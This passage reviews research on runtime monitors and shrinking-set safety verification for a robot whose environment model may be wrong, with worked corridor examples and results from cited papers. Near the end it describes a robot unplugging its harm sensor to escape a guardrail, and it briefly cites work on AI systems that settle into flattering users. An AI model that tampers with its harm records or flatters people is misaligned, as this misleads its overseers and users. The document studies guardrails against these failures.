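Position works well because the wind is the same everywhere, so data from one cell apply to all the others. The monitor with separate estimates has to estimate the wind again in every cell.

The same would happen in a building with 100 corridors if the model gives each a slip rate of 0.02 and the true rate is 0.08 in all of them. A monitor that learns one shared rate needs about 110 crossings in total, while one that learns a separate rate for each corridor needs about 3,300, or 33 per corridor.

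### Results on 23 environments

Kurečka and colleagues designed a monitor that can use any features the engineers choose. It divides its wealth equally among 300 betting rules, each with random weights on the features, and the rules that bet well soon hold most of the wealth. For an idealised version with infinitely many rules, they prove that the logarithm of the monitor's wealth trails that of any single rule by an amount that grows only logarithmically with time. The gap is also roughly proportional to the number of features, so irrelevant features slow the monitor down.

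The experiments used 18 benchmark chains, with between 4 and 18.8 million states, and five line and grid worlds with wind. The chains' models were either correct or distorted in one of nine ways, and the models of the windy worlds left out the wind. Each model was tested alone and in four versions with margins of error. This made 925 cases, each with 300 runs of 10,000 steps.

In 148 cases, the model was right or its error stayed within the margins. In each of these cases, fewer than 5% of runs had a false alarm, as the theory requires.

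For the other cases, the reference was an ideal monitor that knows the true probabilities. It raised an alarm in 210,221 runs. The new monitor missed 5.0% of these, compared with 15.8% for a score-based monitor and 21.5% for one with separate estimates for each state. The new monitor was faster than the score-based monitor in 35.3% of the runs and slower in 11.6%. It was faster than the monitor with separate estimates in 20.4% and slower in 12.0%. Most of the remaining runs were ties.

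These percentages slightly overstate how well all three monitors perform, because they leave out the runs in which the ideal monitor raised no alarm, about a tenth of all runs with a real mismatch. The score-based monitor was also an adaptation, since the original doesn't test sets. In the adapted version, dividing by the closest model gave an earlier alarm than scaling in 77.2% of runs and a later one in 5.0%, although scaling detected more mismatches overall. For the new monitor, the choice between dividing and scaling made little difference.

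Giving the monitor the right features had a much larger effect. In the windy worlds, a version of the new monitor that received the agent's coordinates detected nearly all the mismatches that the ideal monitor did. It detected almost twice as many as the version without coordinates, three times as many as the score-based monitor, and 5.6 times as many as the monitor with separate estimates. But coordinates suit a steady wind particularly well. They might help much less with a single wet patch in the middle of a grid, and engineers can't always guess in advance what kind of error their model has.

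Computing time is not an obstacle. In the slowest environment, the new monitor took 6.5 milliseconds per step on one processor core.

### Testing what the proof needs

The alarm in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* tests only the expected decrease that the safety proof relies on, so it doesn't respond to model errors that don't affect the proof.

In a simulated building that loses 8% of its heating power, the condition fails in about a quarter of the observations but still holds on average. A monitor that gives all past observations equal weight raised no alarm in 50 runs. One that gives more weight to observations from similar states raised an alarm in all 50, after a median of 3,043 observations.

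The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the proof still applies, because the monitors often missed small errors even when they were always present. When a controller lost 5% of its control input, the condition failed at every step, yet each of the three monitors raised an alarm in at most 19 of 50 runs. With a loss of 20%, all three raised an alarm in every run, after median delays of 1,349 to 2,264 observations.

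### The designs in the corridor

Suppose the engineers have proved the corridor safe for θ = 0.02, the true slip rate is 0.08, and α is 0.05. The best possible bet grows by

D = 0.08 log(0.08/0.02) + 0.92 log(0.92/0.98) = 0.0528

per crossing. The alarm therefore goes off after about log 20 / 0.0528 ≈ 57 crossings, in which the robot slips four or five times. This is the lower limit from Agrawal and colleagues' theorem. The true average is about 67 crossings, because each slip multiplies the wealth by four and the last one usually takes it well past 20.

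A monitor that doesn't know the rate of 0.08 can use the uniform mixture, but learning the rate has a cost. If the observed slip rate equals θ, the logarithm of the wealth after t crossings is about

tD − ½ log(t / (2πθ(1−θ))).

This reaches log 20 after about 110 crossings and nine slips.

The same formula gives the earlier figure for shrinking-set verification, which needs about 600 crossings to certify the limit of 0.05 when θ is 0.02. The growth rate is 0.0121 and the learning cost is about 4.2, so the wealth reaches 20 after (3.0 + 4.2)/0.0121 ≈ 600 crossings.

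The table compares the two designs, both with the uniform mixture.

| True θ | Proof for θ = 0.02 with an alarm | Shrinking-set verification |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | crosses from the start, with at most a 5% chance of ever having to stop | crosses alone after about 600 supervised crossings |
| 0.03 | crosses from the start, but stops needlessly after about 3,600 crossings | crosses alone after about 1,500 supervised crossings |
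| 0.08 | crosses from the start and slips about nine times before the alarm | has at least a 95% chance of never crossing alone |

The single-model proof does better here than its weak guarantee suggests. Suppose the operators think θ has a 90% chance of being 0.02 and a 10% chance of being 0.08. The alarm design then averages 0.9 slips at the unacceptable rate before it stops. If a slip means a dropped parcel, few operators would run 600 supervised crossings to avoid that.

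If a single slip could injure someone, an alarm that sounds only after several slips comes too late. An alarm can still help if harmless events reveal the error first, as the agent's drift in the wind does. In the corridor, the robot might measure small losses of grip long before it falls.

Detection time grows only logarithmically as operators make false alarms rarer. Reducing α from 0.05 to 0.0005, for example, raises the ideal detection time from 57 to 144 crossings. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) uses this slow growth to build a test of one transition model into a policy.

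### Monitoring the set that the verifier covers

The designs can also work together. The verifier proves safety for every model in a set, and the monitor tests whether the environment behaves like some model in that set. If the true model is in the set, the proof holds and the probability of a false alarm is at most α. If it isn't, the proof may not apply, and safety depends on how quickly the monitor detects the mismatch.

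A wider set makes needless alarms less likely but slows detection. The table shows this for the corridor, using the best possible bets when the true θ is 0.08.

| Set of models | Worst-case risk per crossing | Crossings before the alarm | Slips before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.02 only | 0.02 | 57 | 4–5 |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.03 | 101 | 8 |
| 0 to 0.05 | 0.05 | 371 | 30 |

The middle set seems a sensible compromise because it prevents the needless stop at θ = 0.03 while adding only three or four slips at θ = 0.08. The widest set includes every acceptable slip rate but makes the alarm far slower.

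A monitor can also test the plausible set as it shrinks. At each step, its bet only has to be fair under the models that remain. As long as the true model is among them, the monitor's wealth does not grow on average. If the error level is α for coverage and α′ for the monitor, the probability of a false alarm is at most α + α′.

A monitor is useful even though the loop already treats an empty plausible set as an alarm. If the loop tests each corridor separately, small errors in a hundred corridors may take a long time to empty any one set. A monitor with a shared feature can combine the evidence from all of them. It can also keep running after certification in case the environment changes with long use, but supervised trials are still needed.

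## Counterexamples: a true environment that is outside the set or changes

If the initial set doesn't contain the true model, coverage fails from the start, and the error level α no longer guarantees anything. The data may then remove every model, and the empty set serves as a warning. But the data may also leave some false models, and the verifier then certifies whatever is safe under those.

### A list that is too short

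Suppose the engineers think the corridor floor is either dry, with θ = 0, or covered in oil, with θ = 0.5, but θ is actually 0.08. If the gambler splits the first unit of money equally between the two models, six clean crossings in a row are enough to remove θ = 0.5 at α = 0.05. This happens 61% of the time when θ = 0.08. The plausible set then contains only θ = 0, so the worst-case risk is zero and the robot may cross. A slip is impossible under θ = 0, so the first one empties the set, but this warns the operators only after the accident that the proof had ruled out.

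The set may not even keep the false model nearest to the truth, as Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2023) show in *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models*. Their method fits a model to half of the data and uses the other half to compare every model with the fitted one. In one example, the candidate rates are also 0 and 0.5, and the true rate is positive but so small that the event will probably not occur in the sample. The nearest model by relative entropy (D in the earlier growth-rate formulas) is 0.5, because a rate of 0 rules out an event that can happen, but the method usually removes 0.5 and keeps 0.

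Park and colleagues recommend more stable measures of distance, such as total variation, which for a single slip probability is the difference between the two rates. This makes the nearest model easier to find but doesn't make that model safe. In the corridor, the nearest model to θ = 0.08 by total variation is θ = 0.

### Little data about the dangerous place

A set can also be wrong without ever becoming empty. Suppose the building has a ramp with the same floor covering as the corridor. The engineers assume that both have the same slip probability θ, so they pool the data. In fact the probability is 0.02 in the corridor and 0.30 on the ramp. After 12 slips in 600 supervised crossings of the corridor, and no crossings of the ramp, the test excludes every θ from 0.05 upwards, and the verifier permits both routes.

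The robot now uses the ramp for one crossing in 21. Its overall slip rate is (20 × 0.02 + 0.30)/21, or 0.033, which looks just like a constant θ of 0.033. The plausible set shrinks towards this value and will probably never become empty. The verifier keeps certifying the ramp, and the robot falls on 30% of its trips there.

Bengio and colleagues describe the same behaviour for their theories. If the true theory isn't on the list and the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the posterior moves to the theories with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. This relative entropy is measured on the data the agent collects, so places it rarely visits have little effect on it.

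So the agent's own choices affect whether the error is detected. If the robot used the ramp for a third of its crossings, the pooled rate would be 0.113, and the set would become empty after about 800 crossings, including about 80 falls on the ramp. If it uses the ramp for less than about a tenth, the pooled rate stays below 0.05. Economists call the stable case a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which the policy is optimal under the model and the model fits the data the policy produces at least as well as any other model in its class. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (2026) studies such equilibria in MDPs and notes that the policy and the false belief can sustain each other.

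*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies this idea to AI systems that can answer honestly or flatter the user. In some cases, honesty earns more reward, yet both honesty and flattery are equilibria. Rewarding honesty more than flattery may therefore not be enough to correct an agent whose model of the world is wrong.

Separate tests for the corridor and the ramp would prevent the pooling error, but they would require supervised trials on the ramp, which the engineers had hoped to avoid.

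### A floor that changes

The true model can also start inside the set and leave it later. Suppose the robot has crossed the corridor 1,000 times and slipped 10 times. With the uniform mixture and α = 0.05, the plausible range for θ is 0.002 to 0.028. Then someone waxes the floor, and θ jumps to 0.2, four times the limit.

If the robot slips on every fifth crossing from then on, the running intersection becomes empty only after about 245 more crossings and 49 slips. The test assumes a constant θ, so it pools the new crossings with the 1,000 earlier ones. At first, the new slips make the highest remaining value, θ = 0.028, fit the data better, because the overall slip rate is rising towards it. After 105 of the new crossings, the wealth of the gambler betting against 0.028 has fallen from nearly 20 to about 0.012, and it then has to rise all the way back before the test can reject 0.028.

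An ideal bet against θ = 0.028, started at the change and tuned to the new rate, would need only about 13 crossings, with two or three slips, to rule out that value.

The running intersection lengthens the delay here. A set based only on current wealth would include θ = 0.05 again after about 97 crossings with 19 slips, and the robot would switch to the detour. In the earlier example, the running intersection prevented a needless stop when the robot slipped on crossing 159. A long good record increases the delay further. After 10,000 crossings with 100 slips, the running intersection would take about 555 more crossings, with 111 slips, to become empty.

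Some confidence sequences remain valid when the probability drifts, but they cover a different quantity. Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, give one for the running average of a changing mean, and they report that it is the tightest they have found with an explicit formula. In the corridor, the running average of θ stays below 0.05 until 267 crossings after the change, so a correct statement about the average is of little use for predicting the next crossing.

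### Restarts and moving windows

The simplest remedy is to discard old data. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), which tests whether an updated model performs worse than its predecessor, restarts its confidence sequence every 2,000 data points. Under smooth drift, the restarted sequence missed its target in 0.01% of windows, while a sequence without restarts missed the running average 6.3% of the time. With sudden bursts, the miss rates were 6.5% with restarts and 15.6% without, against an allowed 5%. Bursts shorter than the window caused the restarted sequence's remaining excess over 5%.

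Each restarted sequence covers only the average over its own window and has its own chance of error. With α = 0.05 per window, one window in twenty may be wrong, so the operators no longer have a bound on the probability of *ever* being wrong. They could divide α among the windows, but later windows would need more and more data.

Each restart also requires new supervised trials. If the operators restart every 500 crossings, a robot with θ = 0.01 needs roughly 300 supervised crossings at the start of each window before it may cross alone. A robot with θ = 0.02 needs about 600, so it usually wouldn't get permission before the next restart.

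*Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) gives a guarantee for a fixed-length window that moves along with the data, which seems less wasteful. The guarantee holds under any change in the data but is informative only for a limited period. It bounds the number of prediction errors in the window by taking the difference between two running totals. The uncertainty in each total grows with the time since the start, while the window stays the same length. Eventually the uncertainty exceeds the number of errors allowed in the window, and the procedure must then give uninformative predictions most of the time.

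### Change detectors

Another remedy keeps old data until there is evidence of a change. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, start a new confidence sequence at every observation and keep all the earlier ones running. As long as nothing has changed, they should all contain the same true value. The detector raises an alarm when no value is in all of them. Sequences started after the floor changes are based only on slippery crossings, so they soon share no value with the old ones.

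If each sequence has error level α, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α. This is a much weaker guarantee than that of a single confidence sequence. At α = 0.05, the guaranteed average is only 20 crossings. Guaranteeing an average of at least 10,000 crossings requires α = 0.0001.

Shekhar and Ramdas also show how to keep the stronger guarantee by giving the sequence that starts at observation n an error level of 6α/(π²n²). The total probability of a false alarm is then at most α. But later sequences need stronger evidence, so the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change and has no upper limit. For an ideal bet in the corridor, the delay is about 73 crossings if the change comes after 1,000 crossings and about 131 if it comes after a million.

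The table compares the methods when θ jumps from 0.01 to 0.2 after 1,000 crossings. The last three rows assume ideal bets against θ = 0.028, so real detectors would take longer.

| Method | Crossings before the robot stops | Slips |
|---|---|---|
| Running intersection | 245 | 49 |
| Current wealth only | 97 | 19 |
| Detector with at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm | 73 | 15 |
| Detector with at least 10,000 crossings on average before a false alarm | 39 | 8 |
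| Bet started at the moment of the change | 13 | 2–3 |

A detector that isn't given the old value of θ must first estimate it. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) explains that there must be enough data before the change to make the estimation error small compared with the jump. For a jump of 0.19 and α = 0.0001, the delay bound that Shekhar and Ramdas prove for bounded data requires about 30,000 crossings before the change. That is surely far more than a detector needs in practice. The detector doesn't need this earlier data if the operators specify the acceptable values in advance, such as θ ≤ 0.05, and only want an alarm when θ leaves that range.

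After an alarm, the loop must restart from the initial set, and the robot must take the detour until new trials certify the corridor. The α + ε bound doesn't apply between the change and the alarm, and no detector can restore it for that period, because if θ can jump at any moment, data from past crossings can't bound the risk of the next one.

### A limit on the drift

The engineers need to assume a limit on how fast the environment changes before they can draw conclusions about the next crossing. *Positioning a Movable Antenna Without CSI* (2026), which presents a method for learning where an antenna gets the best signal, shows how such a limit affects the set. Its error bound adds a term for outdated data to the usual term for noise. The added term is proportional to the total change during the window and to the square root of the window's length.

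Suppose θ can change by at most 0.00002 per crossing, and the robot slips on 1% of its crossings. If it uses only the last 200 crossings, the test does not rule out rates up to 0.062, and θ could have risen by 0.004 since the start of the window, so the upper end is 0.066. With 500 crossings, the upper end is 0.038 + 0.010 = 0.048, and with 2,000 it is 0.022 + 0.040 = 0.062. The robot can use the corridor only with the 500-crossing window, because 200 crossings provide too little data and 2,000 include data that are too old.

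Certificates also expire under this assumption. If the upper end is 0.028 today and the robot stops collecting data, allowing for drift of 0.00002 per crossing raises the upper end to the limit of 0.05 after 1,100 crossings. Someone also has to justify the figure of 0.00002, and waxing the floor would change the rate faster than that.

Kurečka and colleagues use fixed sets, which need no drift rate because the probabilities may vary freely within them at every step. But past data then cannot justify shrinking a set, because probabilities that have stayed in one part of it may later move to another.

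### Transitions that nobody has seen

An environment that never changes can still have an outcome so rare that it hasn't occurred yet. Suppose a floor panel gives way with probability one in ten million each time the robot crosses it. The robot has a 90% chance of completing a million crossings without the panel giving way.

The hidden outcome adds at most one in ten million to the risk of a single crossing, which is negligible. But it matters a great deal if the specification requires that the robot *never* fall through the floor, however long it works. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads is possible and 0 if it isn't, and no finite run of tails can settle which is true.

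As in the sampling experiments, engineers have to supply either a list of the possible outcomes or a minimum probability for each. They might be able to omit a fall through the floor from the list because of how the building is constructed. A weaker option is to supply only the number of possible outcomes. Once the robot has seen that many different outcomes, it can rule out any others.

If every possible outcome has at least a known minimum probability, then not seeing an outcome after many crossings is evidence that it is impossible. Kueffner and colleagues consider this assumption mild in many settings, such as chemical reactions, whose rates usually have known bounds. They also quote the opposite view, that for rare faults it may be easier to know which transitions are possible than to know a minimum probability. Neither assumption helps if the model has no state for the event or if the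 robot can't observe which state it is in.

If the list of outcomes is wrong, the monitor of Kurečka and colleagues raises an alarm as soon as an outcome occurs that is impossible under every model in the set, but that alarm comes too late for the floor panel.

### Harm and recorded harm

In the examples so far, enough crossings of the right kind would in principle have revealed the mistake. Bengio and colleagues describe two theories that data cannot separate. The harm variable equals 1 when harm has *occurred* under the first theory, and when the system has *recorded* harm under the second. The theories otherwise make the same predictions, so as long as the recording works, every observation is equally likely under both. The ratio of their posterior probabilities therefore stays equal to the ratio of their priors, however many times the robot crosses.

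Suppose the first theory has a prior of 0.1 and the second 0.9, and the robot considers unplugging its slip sensor and running across a flooded stretch. The first theory predicts harm with probability 0.3. The second predicts no harm, because nothing would record it. The average weighted by the priors is 0.03, below the limit of 0.05, so a guardrail based on the average permits the action. A guardrail that keeps both theories and uses the worst case blocks the action, because 0.3 is above the limit.

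This protection lasts only until the first time the recording fails. Suppose the robot falls and the log shows nothing, a result that is a hundred times less likely under the first theory than under the second. The first theory's posterior drops from 0.1 to about 0.001. At α = 0.05, Bengio and colleagues' cutoff would be just under 0.005 if it allowed for this theory's prior weight, so the rule removes the theory that describes real harm.

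Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest preventing the first failure. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm in itself, a guardrail that keeps both theories can block the first attempt. This requires the designers to include such a theory in the initial list, and it doesn't help if the sensor breaks by itself.

### Keeping the best forecasters

If no model is likely to be exactly true, one could look for the best models instead. In *Sequential model confidence sets*, Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2026) give each model a loss for every prediction and bet against the claim that it is at least as good as the others. Even if none of the models is true, the set they keep contains all the best models at all times with probability at least 1 − α.

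A model can be "best" in three senses. It is strongly superior if its expected loss at every time is no higher than any other model's. It is uniformly weakly superior if, for every t, its *average* expected loss up to time t is no higher than any other model's. It is weakly superior at time t if this average is no higher at that particular t, so the best model can change over time. The running intersection is valid for the first two senses but not the third, because a model that was poor last year may be among the best now.

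Arnold and colleagues compared nine methods for forecasting wind gusts at 166 German weather stations from 2016 to 2023, while the weather service made three major changes to the underlying model. At 55 stations, some methods dropped out of the set and returned towards the end of the period. At another 55, at least one method repeatedly left and returned. A running intersection would have permanently discarded each of these methods the first time it left.

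In a simulation with 49 forecasters, the set contained an average of about eight after 1,000 observations and always included the best one. In a comparison of six forecasts of weekly Covid deaths in the United States, the two that combined other teams' predictions always stayed in the set. One epidemiological model dropped out sooner than a naive rule that repeated the previous week's figure.

These results help in choosing a forecast, but the best model may still be unsafe. In the earlier corridor example, the two models are θ = 0 and θ = 0.5, and suppose the true slip rate is 0.08. If the loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, its expected value is 0.08 for the first model and 0.25 for the second. The best model under this loss predicts that the robot never slips. A logarithmic loss reverses the ranking because the first model's expected loss is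 infinite, but neither model has the true slip rate.

A good average can also hide poor predictions in dangerous conditions. In another simulation, Arnold and colleagues use a forecaster that is perfect from Monday to Saturday and slightly worse than some others on Sundays. It is uniformly weakly superior, so the method is designed to keep it. If a cleaner mops the corridor on Sundays, a robot that relies on this forecaster has the wrong model on the day the floor is wet, even though that model is the best on average. The strong definition would reject this forecaster, but then no forecaster in the simulation qualifies as best.

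### A bound in place of a probability

Control engineers often assume a maximum size for disturbances but nothing about their probabilities. *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* (Ho, Le and colleagues, 2021) uses such a bound to build nested sets of models. A model stays in the set as long as each observation is consistent with the model and some disturbance within the bound. If the bound is right, the data can't remove the true model, so there is no error level α.

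For example, suppose that each second a robot doesn't steer, its distance from the centre of its lane is multiplied by an unknown factor a and then changed by a disturbance of at most 0.1 in either direction. If the distance goes from 2 to 3.1 in one second without steering, then 2a lies between 3.0 and 3.2, so this single observation excludes every value of a outside the range 1.5 to 1.6.

The result depends on the bound being correct. Suppose a is really 1.4 and a gust of 0.3 produced the observation. The true value is now outside the set, and later data can't bring it back. If the next second is calm, the distance goes from 3.1 to 4.34, which implies a value between 1.37 and 1.43. No value fits both observations, so the set becomes empty, which is a sign of the error. But if a gust of 0.4 follows instead, the distance goes to 4.74, and values from 1.50 to 1.56 fit both observations. The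 set has shrunk without any sign of a problem, but it still excludes the true value. A bound of 0.5 would have kept the true value in the set, but the first observation would then have only narrowed the set to values from 1.3 to 1.8.

Ho and colleagues also give a weaker guarantee than shrinking-set verification does. Their algorithm picks one model consistent with the data, controls the system as if that model were nearly right, and switches to another when the data contradict it. It doesn't check each action against every remaining model. Under their assumptions about the controller and the choice of models, the total number of mistakes and the worst possible deviation of the state are both finite.

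In the paper's simplest example, the state x should stay between −1 and 1, and both the factor that multiplies x and the strength of the steering are unknown. If the factor lies between −2 and 2 and the strength between 1 and 2, the paper's bound allows up to 140 seconds outside the target range, assuming one step per second. The bound on the deviation grows exponentially with the size of the initial set. This may be acceptable for a machine that can recover from leaving the range, but it wouldn't be for a robot on a staircase.

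In the main experiment, the algorithm had to swing up and balance a pole on a moving cart. Across 900 combinations of parameters, noise and disturbances, it did only slightly worse than a controller that knew the true model. The disturbances in these tests stayed within the assumed bound.
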